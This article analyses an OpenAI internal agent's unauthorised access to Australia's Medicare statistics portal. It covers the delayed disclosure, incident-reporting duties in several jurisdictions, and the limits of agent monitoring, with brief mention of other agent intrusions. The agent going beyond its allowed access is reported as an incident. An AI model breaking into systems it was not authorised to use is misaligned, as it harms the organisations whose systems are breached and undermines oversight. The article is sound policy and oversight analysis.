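Australia's government has published much of its correspondence about the intrusion there. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from these messages.

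Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

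OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It found the activity while searching through billions of past training and test runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says this review followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, describing a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had found and offering a briefing and supporting evidence.

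The email went to the address the agency gives the public for reporting security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and nobody noticed the message until 2.12pm on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began assessing it, started checking after the weekend whether the flaw was real, and confirmed on 15 September that it was. According to Bot Mutiny, which draws on reporting by the Guardian, staff told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the same day.

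The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until around 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. By then, government staff were worried that the company might announce the breach before ministers were ready. Two days later the breach was public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

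### The company's delay and the government's

The Australian prime minister's office heard about the intrusion 92 days after it happened. OpenAI had no record of the incident for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least another 29 days without telling Australia. The Australian government took the last nine days to pass the news to senior officials. OpenAI was therefore responsible for about 90% of the delay, although it did not know about the intrusion for much of that time.

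OpenAI has said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its reason for waiting was weak, because a two-line warning in August would have let Services Australia start repairs while OpenAI continued investigating. The flaw was still there when staff checked the portal in September, so anyone else who found it before then could have used it.

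Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Bot Mutiny reports that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it.

The government's delay was shorter but mostly avoidable. Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre, but OpenAI's message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The message was also easy to underestimate because OpenAI presented the incident mainly as a flaw in the portal, and an agency will sensibly check a reported flaw before alerting ministers. If OpenAI had written in the subject line that an AI agent had already broken in, staff would have had more reason to escalate immediately.

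A reporting duty could have shortened both delays by setting a deadline and naming an office to receive the report. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August, the three-day limit in New York and Illinois would have expired on 15 August, the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches on 17 August, and California's 15-day limit on 27 August. Even a report filed on California's deadline would have arrived two weeks before the email. But the states' definitions of a reportable incident would almost certainly not have covered the event.

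None of these laws would have sent the report to Australia, either. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU can share incident information with a foreign government once the two have a confidentiality agreement. A report to the EU might therefore have reached Australia, but only if such an agreement existed and European officials realised that Australia needed to know.

A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident. To shorten such delays, companies need to monitor their agents more closely. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it based this claim on tests carried out afterwards, when it knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Küsters is sceptical of such monitoring, because software that can spot misbehaviour in one agent's reasoning will not necessarily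 produce useful alerts across millions of runs.

### Comparing the instruments

Voluntary disclosure produced the fullest account but also one of the slowest notices. On 26 August, OpenAI published thousands of words about the Hugging Face incident but did not mention the Medicare breach, which its security team had recorded two weeks earlier. Officials therefore cannot assume that a company that is frank about one incident has told them about the others.

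The EU obtained more information than California did. It received a report on Hugging Face and could demand more information when it wanted it. California also had a reporting duty in force, but its definition is so narrow that California received no report under it about an intrusion by a company based in San Francisco. The wording of the duty and the power to ask further questions probably explain much of the difference.

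The EU's duty may have had less effect than this comparison suggests. OpenAI had already announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, so the AI Office would have heard about it anyway. OpenAI may have filed its report because it thought the Act required one, because it had signed the code, or because silence would have looked bad once its role was public. A report about an incident that neither the public nor the victim knew about would be much better evidence that the duty works, but none of these four intrusions is known to have led to one.

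The four known cases also don't reveal how many intrusions remain secret, because they are consistent with very different rates of secrecy. If outsiders notice half of all intrusions and developers later find and disclose half of the rest, a quarter stay secret, or one for every three that become public. If outsiders notice only a fifth and developers disclose only a fifth of the rest, 64% stay secret, or nearly two for every one that becomes public.

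Three of the four incidents involve OpenAI, which might mean that its agents misbehave more often than other companies' agents do. OpenAI may also have looked harder, since it found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own records, or outside researchers may have paid it more attention after the Hugging Face incident. Officials who rank companies by their number of reported incidents would discourage them from reviewing their own records.

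### Proposals to widen the duties

At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after such incidents, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). OpenAI had announced an internal framework on 16 September to speed up its reporting, and disclosed several more cases of models behaving in unintended ways.

OpenAI has also called for California to widen SB 53. A company might want a broader duty because it would bind competitors too, and would keep the company from looking uniquely dangerous for disclosing more than they do. It would also make clear to the company's staff when they have to report, and OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach suggests they need that clarity.

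California issued an order in September and announced further plans in November, but an order cannot change SB 53's statutory definition of a critical safety incident. Lawmakers finished passing bills for the year on 31 August, and the new legislature first meets on 7 December. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to bring it into force at once. For now, a developer whose agents repeated the Hugging Face intrusion could again conclude that it owed California no report.

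Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of events that reveal unexpected abilities in dangerous fields or failures of safety and security, even if nobody is hurt. That would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, but RubyGems might still fall outside the requirement if officials accepted OpenAI's account. To limit the burden on companies, they propose a simple first notice, followed by the details, where a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could then have warned Australia in August without finishing its investigation.

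They also think that many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face incident, could have longer deadlines. That would be reasonable for information that officials use to study trends or write policy, but a mistake for notifying an organisation whose systems an agent has entered, since it may still be exposed. A law could set a short deadline for warning the victim and a longer one for explaining the causes to a regulator.

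Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and in November it announced that it would place legal duties on AI developers. Information Age expects dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Until that legislation takes effect, Australian agencies will depend largely on voluntary reports from developers.
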